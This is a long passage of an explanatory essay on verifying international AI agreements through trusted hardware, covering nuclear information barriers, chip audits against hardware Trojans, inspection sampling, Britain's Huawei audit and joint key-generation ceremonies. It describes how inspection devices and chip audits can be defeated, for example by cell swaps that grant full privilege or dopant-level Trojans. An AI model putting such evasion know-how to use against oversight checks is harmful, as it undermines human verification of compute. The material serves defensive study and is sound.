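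The history of the missile scheme is less certain than the mathematics. Klaus Schmeh's 2018 article on ScienceBlogs relied on an account Simmons wrote about 20 years after the discovery, partly from old notes he could no longer follow. A reader told Schmeh that SALT II did not require cuts in Minuteman missiles and that Simmons may have confused them with the later MX. According to Simmons's account, the NSA, which had helped develop the protocol, thought the attack worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the scheme, and Simmons attributed this to its cost.

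### A plutonium detector built in Sarov

The most serious attempt at shared equipment began in 1996, when the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set up the Trilateral Initiative at Russia's suggestion to work out how the agency could monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning secrets. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the participants first looked for a measurement that could not reveal anything classified. They found none and settled on information barriers. They also decided that the device would check only whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount, which was easier than proving that an object was a warhead.

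The United States, Russia and the IAEA then had to decide who would supply the equipment. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) explains that if the IAEA had supplied it, the United States or Russia would have examined the device by undisclosed methods, and might have rejected it without giving a reason or returning it. If the device passed, the IAEA would have had to make sure that nobody had tampered with it during the examination. The three parties therefore agreed to design, build, test and authenticate the equipment together.

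The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, after new governments in Washington and Moscow lost interest. Its final report found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. Yet VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* reports that, at a 2014 seminar, Shea listed instrument authentication among the unresolved issues. The measurements worked, but the parties had not settled how each could check the equipment without making the others doubt it.

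A green light on an inspection device proves little by itself. In the early 2000s, the Americans demonstrated an information barrier on a classified weapon component to Russian visitors in the United States. According to Alexander Glaser, quoted in Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*, one of the Russians remarked that the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery.

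The two countries' laboratories continued after 2002 with a device called AVNG (attribute verification with neutrons and gamma rays). According to Smith and MacArthur's (2019) bibliography *AVNG*, all three parties to the initiative had taken part in the initial design, the United States paid for the device, and the Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF built it in the closed city of Sarov. This time Russia was the host and the Americans were the inspectors.

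The AVNG measurement system filled a shielded room and had two modes. In closed mode, for secret objects, it showed only red and green lights. In open mode, for test samples, it also displayed the full measurements on a monitor. Open mode would be useless as a check if the device could behave differently in closed mode, so the designers used two computers. One analysed the radiation, and the other controlled the modes and received information from the first but could send nothing back. The measuring computer therefore could not detect whether an object was secret. Containers for test samples had two grooves, which optical sensors had to detect before open mode would start, as Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues describe in *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System*.

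VNIIEF demonstrated AVNG over three days in June 2009. The American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site, connected by telephone, and each afternoon they watched a video of that morning's work. To check that the video was genuine, they handed over an object each morning that the Russians could not have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the recording. They also telephoned at moments they chose and asked the operators to wave at the camera. According to *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, the observers also chose which plutonium sample the operators would measure next.

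The contents of the samples were known because Russian laboratories had measured and sealed them and American scientists had checked the data. The mass threshold was 2 kilograms, and plutonium counted as weapons-grade if it had less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239. A 3.5-kilogram weapons-grade sample turned all three lights green. The operators also measured 1-kilogram samples and a decoy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. On the last day they filled in the grooves on a container of plutonium that was not weapons-grade, so that AVNG would treat it as secret. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that the lights were correct every time, and that the system shut itself down when the operators opened a door or cut the power.

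The last day's measurement ruled out a device that showed green for every object in closed mode. It could not rule out a switch that an operator would use only for a real warhead, since the Russians knew which objects were tests. The control computer was the obvious place for such a switch, because it had access to both the mode setting and the results. Thron and colleagues accept that such measures generally produce layers of confidence rather than certainty. The IAEA would still have had to authenticate the device for itself.

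*AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010) concluded that adversaries can design a measuring system together, but only with a great deal of work. Although the experts met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly calls, Luke thought they should have communicated more. Luke also expected the host to supply even jointly designed equipment, because it must meet the safety and security rules of the host's nuclear plant. The inspector then has the harder job of proving that nobody has altered the device.

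### Simpler devices

Sandia took a different approach with the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), which it developed around 2000. TRIS compares an object's gamma rays with a template, a recording from a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The comparison takes minutes with a simple detector, whereas systems like AVNG need hours and a better detector. But the template is secret, and someone has to store it.

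Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001) describe how TRIS separates the electronics that handle classified data (the red side) from those that show the result (the black side). Russia's other main weapons laboratory, VNIITF, evaluated the "trusted processor" that Sandia had developed for such devices, then started developing its own, according to *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007), a paper written jointly with a Sandia engineer. The evaluation therefore did not lead to a shared processor, even though the two laboratories were on good enough terms to publish together. Sandia has since built two more generations of TRIS, and *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* still lists easier authentication and certification among the improvements sought.

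Britain and Norway designed an information barrier together, so both could check the design, and published the circuit diagrams and software so that others could check it too. Their project, launched in 2007, was the first to develop such a device with a country that has no nuclear weapons, and a report from the UK-Norway Initiative (2010) describes it as a process of building trust. The first prototype detected cobalt-60 as a stand-in for weapons material, and the next measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. But they bought the parts commercially, including a modern 8-bit processor, and a circuit diagram can't show what is inside a purchased chip. Glaser also thought the device had become too complicated, as people added features until nobody fully understood it.

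Kütt and Glaser chose a simpler processor from the 1970s. Their device uses an Apple IIe, an early home computer, whose 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors and runs at one million cycles per second. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502 and reconstructed its entire circuit, so an inspector would know where every transistor belongs. It is also hard to believe that anyone planted a backdoor in the chip to defeat warhead inspections, because those inspections had not been designed when the chip was.

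The two researchers built a pair of circuit boards, one to power a standard sodium-iodide gamma detector and one to turn its pulses into numbers. The computer records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into 256 channels, and merges these into 12 broad groups. It then compares the count in each group, Mᵢ, with the template's count, Tᵢ:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

A large χ² means that the object differs from the template. At 2,000 gamma rays per second, a typical rate for an inspection, a measurement takes two to three minutes.

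The two researchers used cobalt-60 to represent the genuine warhead and the same source with a little caesium-137 added to represent the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the χ² values clearly separated the two. They chose the pass mark of 100 arbitrarily, and real parties would have to negotiate it. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes, roughly two pages of text, and Princeton Engineering says the design costs about $250.

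The experiment shows that a very simple processor is powerful enough for this job. But the experiment used weak laboratory sources, not weapons material, and no rival tried to defeat it. Factories also still make the 6502, so a chip with this old design may be new, and a counterfeit of the same size made with modern methods could hold more than a billion transistors. Kütt and Glaser suggest examining the chips with X-ray microscopes or proving their age. An inspector would also have to check the computer's other chips and the modern parts on the two boards.

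*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a Sandia design that divides the work between host and inspector instead of simplifying the processor. The host supplies the hardware for the red side, which handles secret data, and the inspector supplies the firmware that runs on it. Each party also brings its own black side to receive the result. The host's hardware limits what can leave the red side, even if the inspector's firmware is malicious, and the inspector knows what the program should compute.

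This division protects the host better than it protects the inspector. The host's hardware could run the inspector's program correctly in every test, then alter the answer for a real warhead. The inspector would still have to examine the processor, so the division reduces the problem of trusting hardware but doesn't remove it.

### What carries over to AI chips

Several of these methods would work for AI chips with few changes. Two governments could design equipment together, seal it jointly and dismantle a random sample. They could test it on computing jobs with known results, as the Americans tested AVNG on known plutonium. The hard part would be preventing a chip from detecting the test. AVNG's designers could hide the system's mode from the measuring computer, but an AI chip handles all the data in a job, and any of that data could trigger a backdoor.

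An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, roughly 19 million times as many as a 6502. The older processor couldn't monitor an H100 either, because it reads at most one byte per cycle, or about a million bytes a second, while a single 400-gigabit network cable in a data centre can carry 50 billion. It could still do a small but decisive job, such as comparing two hashes computed by faster, untrusted machines. Some newer proposals for AI use optical links so that neither side has to trust the other's processor.

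Even a large, complicated information barrier is separate from the object it measures, and the evidence reaches it as radiation, which a host can't easily fake. A root of trust inside an AI chip lacks this advantage because its attestation comes from the chip under inspection. A barrier also runs a few fixed tests on an object while inspectors are present, whereas an AI chip may run new software every day for years with no inspector there. The nuclear experience is therefore a better guide to separate monitoring devices in data centres than to roots of trust like the H100's.

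The arms control record also suggests that building trust in equipment takes a long time. AVNG, a device that answered three questions about plutonium, was being planned by 2001 and was demonstrated in 2009. Luke attributes part of the delay to budgets and politics, so a well-funded effort could move faster. But Kütt and Glaser found in 2019 that, after about 30 years of research, no information barrier had satisfied both a host with classified objects and an inspector. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that secure new AI chips would take at least two extra years, which looks optimistic given that record.

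## Can rival states audit a chip well enough to trust it?

An inspector could account for all 4,237 transistors in a 6502 processor. A modern security chip has millions, so inspectors need software to compare it with its design. The first two conditions for a shared root of trust are that the design contains no backdoor and that the finished chips match the design. An audit has to establish both, but it can't establish who else holds the chips' keys.

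### An existing design or a new one

Both states need a design they are allowed to read in full. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare adapting an existing design with creating a new one together. They see several problems with commercial security chips: companies design them with weaker attackers in mind, rush them to market, and often tie them so closely to their own processors that other manufacturers could not copy the security part alone.

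Open designs avoid most of these problems. Aarne and Petrie name Caliptra and OpenTitan as promising examples. OpenTitan is a complete security chip developed by Google, the British non-profit lowRISC and others. Caliptra is only one block of a larger chip, and auditors would have to examine the rest of that chip too, so OpenTitan is the easier starting point for a separate chip such as the guarantee processor.

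A published design may still contain a weakness too subtle for readers to spot. Aarne and Petrie mention Dual_EC_DRBG and an older American encryption standard, DES, which IBM developed in the 1970s with the NSA's involvement. They argue that if rivals design a chip together and have to justify every choice to each other, neither could easily slip in a weakness. But a state may have a good reason for a choice and refuse to give it. Critics long suspected that the unexplained tables of numbers at the core of DES hid a weakness. In 1994 one of its designers, Don Coppersmith, revealed that IBM had chosen the tables to resist a form of attack that the NSA wanted to keep secret.

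Aarne and Petrie suggest auditing an existing processor but possibly designing a new secure enclosure jointly. Auditors can check the processor's logic and firmware after the fact, partly with mathematical proofs, but nobody can prove in the same way that a casing will resist tampering. This division seems sensible because OpenTitan and Caliptra have already had years of public scrutiny, while a new processor would have had none when the states began to rely on it. Aarne and Petrie also consider fitting duplicate processors from each bloc.

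### From source code to layout

The audit starts with the source code, which describes what each of the chip's registers (small storage cells) will hold after each clock tick. Engineers from both sides read the code and simulate it. They can also use formal verification, in which software proves that a property holds for every possible input. For example, they might prove that the chip never runs firmware without checking its signature. This method can catch a backdoor that opens only for one 128-bit number, which testers could never find.

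A proof covers only the properties someone thought to state. The proof about signatures, for example, could hold even if the chip leaked a key through the timing of its replies. The remedy is to state more properties, or to prove that the design does exactly what a full specification requires. Researchers have done the latter for seL4, an operating-system kernel of roughly 10,000 lines of code, but it took years. Automation is reducing part of this work. *ATLAS* (2026) presents a method in which a language model identifies what an attacker might target in a chip and writes the properties for the proof software to check. Each side could use its own model and proof software.

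Most of the audit effort belongs at the design stage. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a NIST paper by Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), rates the danger of hardware Trojans from 0 to 10, where 10 means that the designer, the integrator (who combines the parts of the design) and the manufacturer are all conspiring. The rating falls to 8 if the manufacturer is not involved and to 6 if the designer is not. These ratings are only a rough ranking. The paper treats the designer as the greater threat because a designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that almost never occurs by accident, whereas a manufacturer has to add hardware that an inspector might notice.

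Software then turns the source code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. An equivalence checker compares the two, which *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) describes as a normal step in chip design. The checker pairs each register in the source code with its counterpart in the netlist. If f is the logic that feeds the register in the source code and g is the logic that feeds it in the netlist, the checker tries to prove that

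f(x) ⊕ g(x) = 0

for every input x, meaning that the two never give different results. This is the strongest link in the audit, because it is a proof and chip companies already do it routinely.

Some attacks could still evade an audit. Hashmat and colleagues showed that a corrupted checker can fail to report added logic, so each side should run its own checker. Engineers add circuits for factory testing after producing the first netlist, and may hire another company to do it. They usually run the equivalence check with these circuits switched off, so a backdoor in them would pass unless the auditors examined them separately. The checker would also miss a malicious circuit inside a cell, because it relies on the cell library's description of what each cell does.

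Next, software arranges the gates and wires into a layout, a file containing the shapes that the foundry will print. A layout-versus-schematic checker works out the netlist of transistors and wires that these shapes form and compares it with the approved one. Both sides can then record a hash of the approved file and confirm that the foundry received it unaltered. The foundry must still adjust the shapes for its equipment before it makes the masks, the stencils used to print the chip. A malicious change at that point would come after all the software checks.

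Designers can make it harder for a foundry to insert a hardware Trojan, for example by leaving little empty space for extra circuits. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) tested such defences against four Trojans on more than 60 layouts of three open-source designs. All the defences left the chips open to attack, and some had no effect, so auditors have to inspect the silicon itself.

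### From layout to finished chip

The best public test of such an inspection is a 2023 experiment by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, reported in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. One team played the attacker and another the inspector, using four real chips. *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (Ruhr University Bochum, 2023) explains that Moos had designed the chips as a doctoral student. Since nobody could alter the finished chips, the attackers altered the design files so that each chip appeared to contain four extra logic cells and six replaced ones. The inspectors did not know where the changes were.

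The inspectors ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, then took several thousand images of the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope. Their software aligned the images with the layout and compared them cell by cell. The four chips came from successive generations of manufacturing technology, labelled in nanometres, with smaller numbers meaning finer features.

| Generation | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
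|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 |

The inspectors found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris caused many of the false alarms. A few hundred alarms per chip is manageable because a person can recheck each image.

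The three misses could have come from poor images, which a better microscope would fix, or from cells that look too much alike. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* re-examined the same data to find out which. It compared the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections between layers, and averaged many copies of each type of cell to remove noise. This method found every change the attackers had made, including the three missed earlier.

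But the study also found pairs of cells in all four generations that do opposite things and look almost or exactly the same. One example is the XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal, and the XOR gate, which outputs 1 when they differ. Security circuits constantly check whether two bits are equal, and swapping one gate for the other reverses the result. In the 28 nm library, five pairs of cells with different functions had identical patterns of vias.

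To show the danger, the researchers altered the layout of Ibex, the open-source processor that OpenTitan uses. Three cell swaps at 65 nm, or two at 28 nm, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They did not manufacture the altered processor. Designers can counter this attack by leaving the confusable cells out of the design. Banning nine types of cell from the 28 nm version increased the chip's area by 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. An attacker could still insert a banned cell, but it would no longer resemble the cell that belonged there. Two states designing a chip for audit should impose this rule before they produce the netlist.

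Another kind of Trojan leaves the shapes unchanged. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that an attacker could alter only the doping, the traces of other elements that determine how silicon conducts. This could, for example, weaken the random-number generator that a root of trust may use to create keys. The wires and cells would look normal under an ordinary electron microscope. Special imaging can make doping visible, but according to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, it would probably be expensive and difficult across a whole chip. That study does not cover such attacks, and it acknowledges that no practical defence exists against a foundry that can do anything it likes.

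Imaging a chip from the back shows the cells but not all the wiring above them. To check the wiring, a laboratory has to strip off the metal layers and photograph them one at a time. Baker and colleagues list the full task, matching a scanned layout to the original source code, as an open research problem.

Larger chips also take longer to image. The inspectors took about 36 hours to image just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. At that speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years for an H100, which measures about 814 square millimetres, and its much finer features would need sharper images. Specialised laboratories can work faster. The inspectors found every change at 40 nm, so a small, separate security chip made with that technology would still be far easier to audit than a root of trust inside an H100.

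The last object to check is the package. Inspectors can compare X-ray images with the assembly drawing to confirm that the package contains the right number of pieces in the right places. A counterfeit piece of silicon with the right outline would pass this check, so the laboratory also has to open some packages and image every piece inside. If the design stores the boot ROM code as visible connections, the laboratory should also read the code from these images, because a compromised chip could return the agreed code when queried but run something else.

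### How many chips to destroy

Inspecting a chip with an electron microscope destroys it, so no chip inspected this way can go into a data centre. X-ray methods can leave a chip intact, but according to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* they either need a particle accelerator or show too little detail. Inspectors therefore have to examine a random sample and infer the condition of the rest.

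Suppose they test a share p of the devices and n devices are compromised. Each compromised device escapes the sample with probability 1 − p, so all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of sampling at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one device in 1,000. The chance of sampling at least one compromised device is then 63 per cent if 1,000 are compromised, but 0.1 per cent if only one is. Their footnote mistakenly describes the formula for this chance as the probability of sampling none.

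How well sampling works therefore depends on what the cheater wants to do. Training a large model in secret takes many compromised chips. Aarne and Petrie note that a few might be enough to fine-tune a model or run it in violation of the rules, though doing so on a large scale would take more. Stealing a powerful model from protected hardware might take only one. The chip numbers in this table are illustrative.

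| Violation | Compromised chips | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a protected model | 1 | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning or running a model on a small scale | 10 | 1% |
| Running a model on a larger scale | 1,000 | 63% |
| Training a large model in secret | 10,000 | 99.995% |

A larger sample won't solve the problem of a single compromised chip, because inspectors would have to destroy 95 per cent of all the chips to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

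The formula also assumes that inspectors can recognise a compromised chip. The original inspectors missed half of the replaced cells at 28 nm, and testing more copies of the same chip would not have helped. If there is an even chance that their method can detect the change at all, the 63 per cent falls to about 32 per cent, and testing more chips can never raise it above 50 per cent.

Cost may further reduce the chance of detection. Aarne and Petrie suggest saving money by imaging only some of the sampled chips in detail. If inspectors imaged one in ten, the chance of catching a given chip with a Trojan that only imaging can reveal would fall to 1 in 10,000. The chance of catching at least one of 1,000 such chips would be about 10 per cent.

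A foundry would struggle to tamper with just one chip, because it prints the same pattern across a whole wafer. A wafer holds roughly 60 chips the size of an H100, so tampering with the masks will usually compromise dozens at once. An attacker who wants a single bad chip would find it easier to swap one during packaging or shipping. Sampling would almost certainly miss the swap, so the two states would also have to guard the production line.

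### Guarding the factory

Aarne and Petrie propose continuous joint oversight of the factories that make guarantee processors. Cameras would run all the time, and each major bloc would have someone on site. Where possible, the manufacturing equipment would make only the approved design, and a representative of an international body would have to authorise any change. Factory staff would undergo background checks for links to intelligence agencies.

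Someone other than the manufacturer would test every chip. Rekhi and colleagues also regard testing as critical, because a corrupt test site could release chips without properly checking them. Aarne and Petrie would therefore assign chips to test sites at random, ship them in tamper-evident packaging, and randomise which customer receives which chips, so that an attacker who got a bad batch through testing could not be sure of buying it. They would also publish the procedures and reward outsiders, including intelligence agencies, for defeating them.

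An attacker would have to corrupt several machines unnoticed, steer the bad chips to a test site it controlled, and hope that none ended up in the sample. Aarne and Petrie conclude that production would probably not be the weakest point, even if the measures were imperfect. That is plausible for attacks that begin in the factory, but the same measures would not catch a backdoor that was already in the approved design.

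In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available countermeasures and found that none is enough alone. They recommend combining several and reserving the strongest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. They also suggest that neutral third parties do the verification, using methods of sharing factory data that protect trade secrets.

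The Crypto AG case is a reason not to rely on neutrality alone. The most convincing arrangement for two rival states may be for each to take home its own random sample of the chips and dismantle it. Nuclear laboratories considered this arrangement for sensors.

Secrecy and politics are likely to be harder problems than installing cameras. Foundries closely guard the details of their processes, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips. Chinese inspectors would need Taiwan's permission to be stationed at its production lines. A separate security chip made with older technology would be easier to inspect, since many countries, including China, have factories that could produce it.

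### Britain's audit of Huawei

Several technology companies let foreign governments inspect their products. Microsoft opened a "transparency centre" in Beijing in 2016 where officials could read its source code. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened one in Zurich in 2018 and offered to let visitors rebuild its software from source code and compare the result with the version on sale. The United States still banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024, citing the Russian government's power over the company. A chip audit would require the vendor to reveal more than software. American export controls cover the technology for designing advanced AI chips, so NVIDIA would probably need the US government's permission to show its designs to Chinese auditors.

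Britain's arrangement with Huawei went much further than these visits. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in 2010 to examine the company's equipment for British telephone networks. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved its programme of work. The head of the NCSC chaired the centre's oversight board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Every year the accountants Ernst & Young checked that the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters.

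The centre's staff could read Huawei's source code, but the networks ran binaries. HCSEC therefore had to show that the two corresponded, which it called binary equivalence. It had done so for eight product builds by the end of 2019, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*. The board described this as "a bespoke project" and not a regular result of Huawei's build process, so the NCSC doubted that it would last. Huawei promised binary equivalence for official versions of all carrier products sold in Britain from December 2020. In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, the board again counted eight builds that met the standard and judged this in line with expectations.

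It had taken nine years to get that far with a cooperative vendor, and software is much easier to compare than silicon. Part of the difficulty was that Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of the same 5G base station in 2019, and HCSEC had to analyse each one separately. The centre completed 42 product evaluations that year and had 39 staff at the end of it. States auditing a chip could avoid some of this work by agreeing on a single design with no variants.

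HCSEC was good at finding flaws. It reported many more in 2019 than in 2018, including basic errors that could let an attacker take a network out of service. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. Yet the HCSEC Oversight Board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. Britain had learned a great deal from the audit about the quality of the equipment, but a deliberate flaw would have been hard to distinguish from so many accidental ones.

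The audit eventually ran into trouble because of a third country, the United States. When it restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, the company began replacing American components, and HCSEC warned that examining hardware would take more effort. Washington tightened the rules in May 2020. That July, the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it doubted that it and HCSEC could still provide enough assurance about them, as the HCSEC Oversight Board reported the following year. Auditors of AI chips would face the same problem whenever a supplier or design changed, and NVIDIA releases a new generation about once a year.

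## Can rivals generate a root secret that neither of them knows?

A chip can pass every inspection and still be useless to a verifier, because somebody may have kept a copy of its keys. Two rivals who trust only their own computers can jointly generate a certificate-signing key that neither of them knows. Doing this for the keys inside individual chips is much harder.

### Flipping a coin with a rival

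Suppose states P and V want a random four-bit number that neither of them controls. P picks 1011, V picks 0110, and they combine the two with ⊕, which gives a 1 wherever the bits differ:

1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101

If P picked its bits at random, all 16 results are equally likely whatever V picks, because each of P's 16 possible numbers leads to a different result. This holds even if V always picks 0000, so only one contributor needs to be honest.

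This works only if V chooses without knowing P's number. If P announces 1011 first and V wants the result to be 0000, V can answer 1011. To prevent this, each side first sends a commitment, which is a hash of its number joined to a long random string. Once both commitments have arrived, the sides reveal their numbers and strings, and each checks the other's against the hash. Without the random string, V could hash all 16 four-bit numbers and see which one matched P's commitment. The computer scientist Manuel Blum published an early protocol of this kind in *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981).

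V can still try two tricks. It can copy P's commitment without knowing what is in it, wait for P to reveal 1011, and reveal the same value, which always makes the result 0000. Including each side's name in its hash stops this. V can also reveal second, see the result before P does, and quit if it dislikes it. If the two then start again, V can make a chosen bit 0 three-quarters of the time instead of half. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no two-party protocol removes this advantage completely. The advantage hardly matters for a long key, because fixing 20 bits this way would take about a million attempts, and P would object long before that.

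Both sides know the result of a coin flip, so it can't serve as a secret key. They can use it to choose which chips to dismantle, or to set public constants like the two points in Dual_EC_DRBG so that nobody knows a hidden relation between the points.

### A key in two halves

To make a secret that neither side knows, P and V each keep their own number and publish only a value computed from it. Cryptographers call this distributed key generation. In many signature schemes the private key is a number x and the public key is gˣ (mod p), where g and p are public. With g = 2 and p = 23, it could go like this:

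| | Secret | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2³ = 8 |
| V | 6 | 2⁶ = 18 (mod 23) |
| Joint key | 3 + 6 = 9, which nobody computes | 8 × 18 = 6 (mod 23) |

The joint public key matches the joint secret, since 2⁹ is also 6 (mod 23). Real keys use numbers so large that nobody can work back from a published value to the secret.

With a suitable signature scheme, such as the one Claus Schnorr proposed in 1989, each state signs with its own half of the key and the two add their results. The whole key never exists anywhere, even during signing. Each state does its part on its own equipment, so they don't need a machine that both trust.

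Here too, both sides must commit to their public values before either reveals one. If V sees P's 8 first, it can choose 5 as the joint secret, calculate the matching public key, 2⁵ = 9 (mod 23), and publish 4, because 8 × 4 = 9 (mod 23). V then knows the whole secret. As a further safeguard, each side can prove that it knows the secret behind its published value.

A key split into two halves is lost if either half is lost. Threshold schemes avoid this by letting any k of n holders act together. When k is two, the secret is the height at which a straight line starts, and each holder has one point on the line. Any two points determine the line, but one point gives no information about the starting height. Higher thresholds use curves. To generate such a key jointly, each participant draws a secret curve, keeps one point on it and gives each of the others a different point. Each participant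 then adds up its points, and the sums lie on a combined curve that nobody has seen.

Torben Pedersen described a protocol of this kind in 1991. In 1999, Rosario Gennaro and colleagues showed that two participants could collude to skew its results by working out the public key both with and without one of them, then getting that one expelled if they preferred the key without it. Finalizing the list of participants before anyone reveals a public value prevents this.

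### The internet's root key

The best-known multinational key belongs to the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into numeric addresses. A security extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures to these records in a chain that ends at one root key. Computers around the world hold the public half of this key as their trust anchor. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the Californian non-profit ICANN, keeps the private half and performs the IANA functions.

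PTI uses the key only in key ceremonies, which are witnessed procedures that follow a script. It usually holds four a year, alternating between secure sites in Virginia and California. Each site has its own seven crypto officers, volunteers from outside ICANN, PTI and Verisign, the American company that signs the root records day to day. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), using the key takes at least seven people in four roles:

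| Role | Number needed | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | Opens the safe room together with the witness |
| Internal witness | 1 | Opens the safe room together with the administrator |
| Safe security controllers | 2 | Give access to the safes with the hardware and the credentials |
| Crypto officers | 3 of 7 | Open their deposit boxes and activate the hardware |

The private key sits inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures without releasing the key. A ceremony goes roughly as follows:

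1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends a file with the public keys it wants signed, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains.
2. The staff open the safe room and the safes. Three officers unlock their deposit boxes, take out their credentials in tamper-evident bags, and insert them into the module one at a time.
3. The administrator carries Verisign's file on removable media to a computer that has no network connection. The staff check the file's hash with Verisign by a separate route, such as reading it aloud.
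4. The module signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day slot in the coming quarter. Each signature lasts at most 21 days.
5. The participants put everything into new sealed bags and return it to the safes.

ICANN streams the ceremonies on video, and IANA's *DNSSEC Information* page links to the scripts, audit logs and photographs. Outside accountants audit the operation every year, and IANA (2026) reports that the audit for the year to November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row without an exception.

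Seven other volunteers hold shares of a key that protects the backups, and any five of them can reconstruct it. The 14 officers and seven share holders listed in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* come from 17 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka and Iceland. Three are American, and one is Chinese and has been a share holder since 2010. A Russian officer served from 2010 to 2023, but no Russian is on the current list.

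Ordinary problems have disrupted the ceremonies. In February 2020 the lock on one of the Californian safes failed, a locksmith had to drill it open, and the ceremony took place four days late. When the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling, some of them sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff and followed the April 2020 ceremony remotely. The staff signed nine months of keys at once instead of three, according to the schedule in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. These measures kept the system running, but for that ceremony one organisation had everything it needed to use the key.

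The next disruption came because the maker of PTI's security modules was leaving the market, so PTI never used the root key it generated in April 2023. The replacement modules needed a new key, KSK-2024, which PTI generated in April 2024. It appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. In July 2026 ICANN reported that more than 95 per cent of the resolvers (the computers that look up addresses) supplying data had adopted it.

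The switch took place as planned on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the switch was complete and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, more than two and a half years after generating the new one. Replacing a root key would be even harder for AI chips if the key's public half were fixed in their boot ROM.

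### Ceremonies that destroy the secret

Some cryptocurrencies use zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a payment is valid without revealing who paid whom. Many of these systems depend on public values computed from a secret number, τ, and anyone who knows τ can forge proofs and create counterfeit coins. To keep τ secret, the developers hold a ceremony in which participants take turns. The first picks a secret number a and publishes gᵃ, the next raises that to a secret power b to get gᵃᵇ, and so on. Each participant also proves that they followed the rules, and is then supposed to delete their number. Since τ is the product of all these numbers, it stays unknown if at least one participant deletes theirs.

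In 2016, six people generated a secret for the cryptocurrency Zcash using a procedure designed to keep any of them from learning it. One of them, the developer Peter Todd, did his part of the computation in a moving car and then destroyed the computer with a blowtorch. Another used a false name and was revealed in 2022 to be Edward Snowden. Ethereum, a much larger cryptocurrency network, opened a similar procedure to the public in 2023 and received more than 140,000 contributions.

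In these ceremonies, unlike the DNSSEC ones, a government that trusts none of the other participants can contribute a number from its own computer and then knows that nobody can reconstruct τ. But the participants destroy their numbers straight away, while the holders of a joint signing key have to guard and use their shares for years.

Honest participants also can't make up for a mistake in the mathematics. In 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, discovered that the 2016 ceremony had published values the system did not need. Anyone who understood the flaw could have used them to create counterfeit coins without knowing τ. The company quietly fixed the flaw and disclosed it in 2019. Two states planning a joint ceremony should expect to spend more effort checking the protocol than watching the participants.

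### Would hostile states accept such a ceremony?

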